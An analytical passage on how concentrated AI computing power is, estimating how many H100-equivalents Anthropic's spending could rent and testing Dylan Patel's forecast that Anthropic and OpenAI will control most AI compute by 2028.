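OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several hyperscalers at once, so the hyperscalers' 71% share doesn't limit how much computing power a developer can use. The share is more useful for working out how many suppliers a developer would need. At the end of 2025, Google owned a quarter of the world's computing power, more than any other company. A developer that wanted half would have needed everything owned by Google, Microsoft and one other hyperscaler.

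In practice, budgets set a much lower limit. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to $40 billion a year. If Anthropic spent all of that on renting chips at $1.20 to $2 per H100-equivalent hour, in line with the prices Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave, it could rent about 2.3 million to 3.8 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, so forecasts based on either company's current share could quickly become too low.

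Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He argues that the two companies will take half of new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. New capacity would then quickly exceed everything built earlier. But two companies that start with less than half can't reach a majority by taking exactly half of what is added, however efficient the new chips are, so the forecast works only if their share of additions rises above half in 2028.

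Patel's forecast could also hold if the hyperscalers still own most chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic could control that computing power through leases. A forecaster who treated the 71% as the hyperscalers' own supply and then added the two developers' capacity would count many chips twice.
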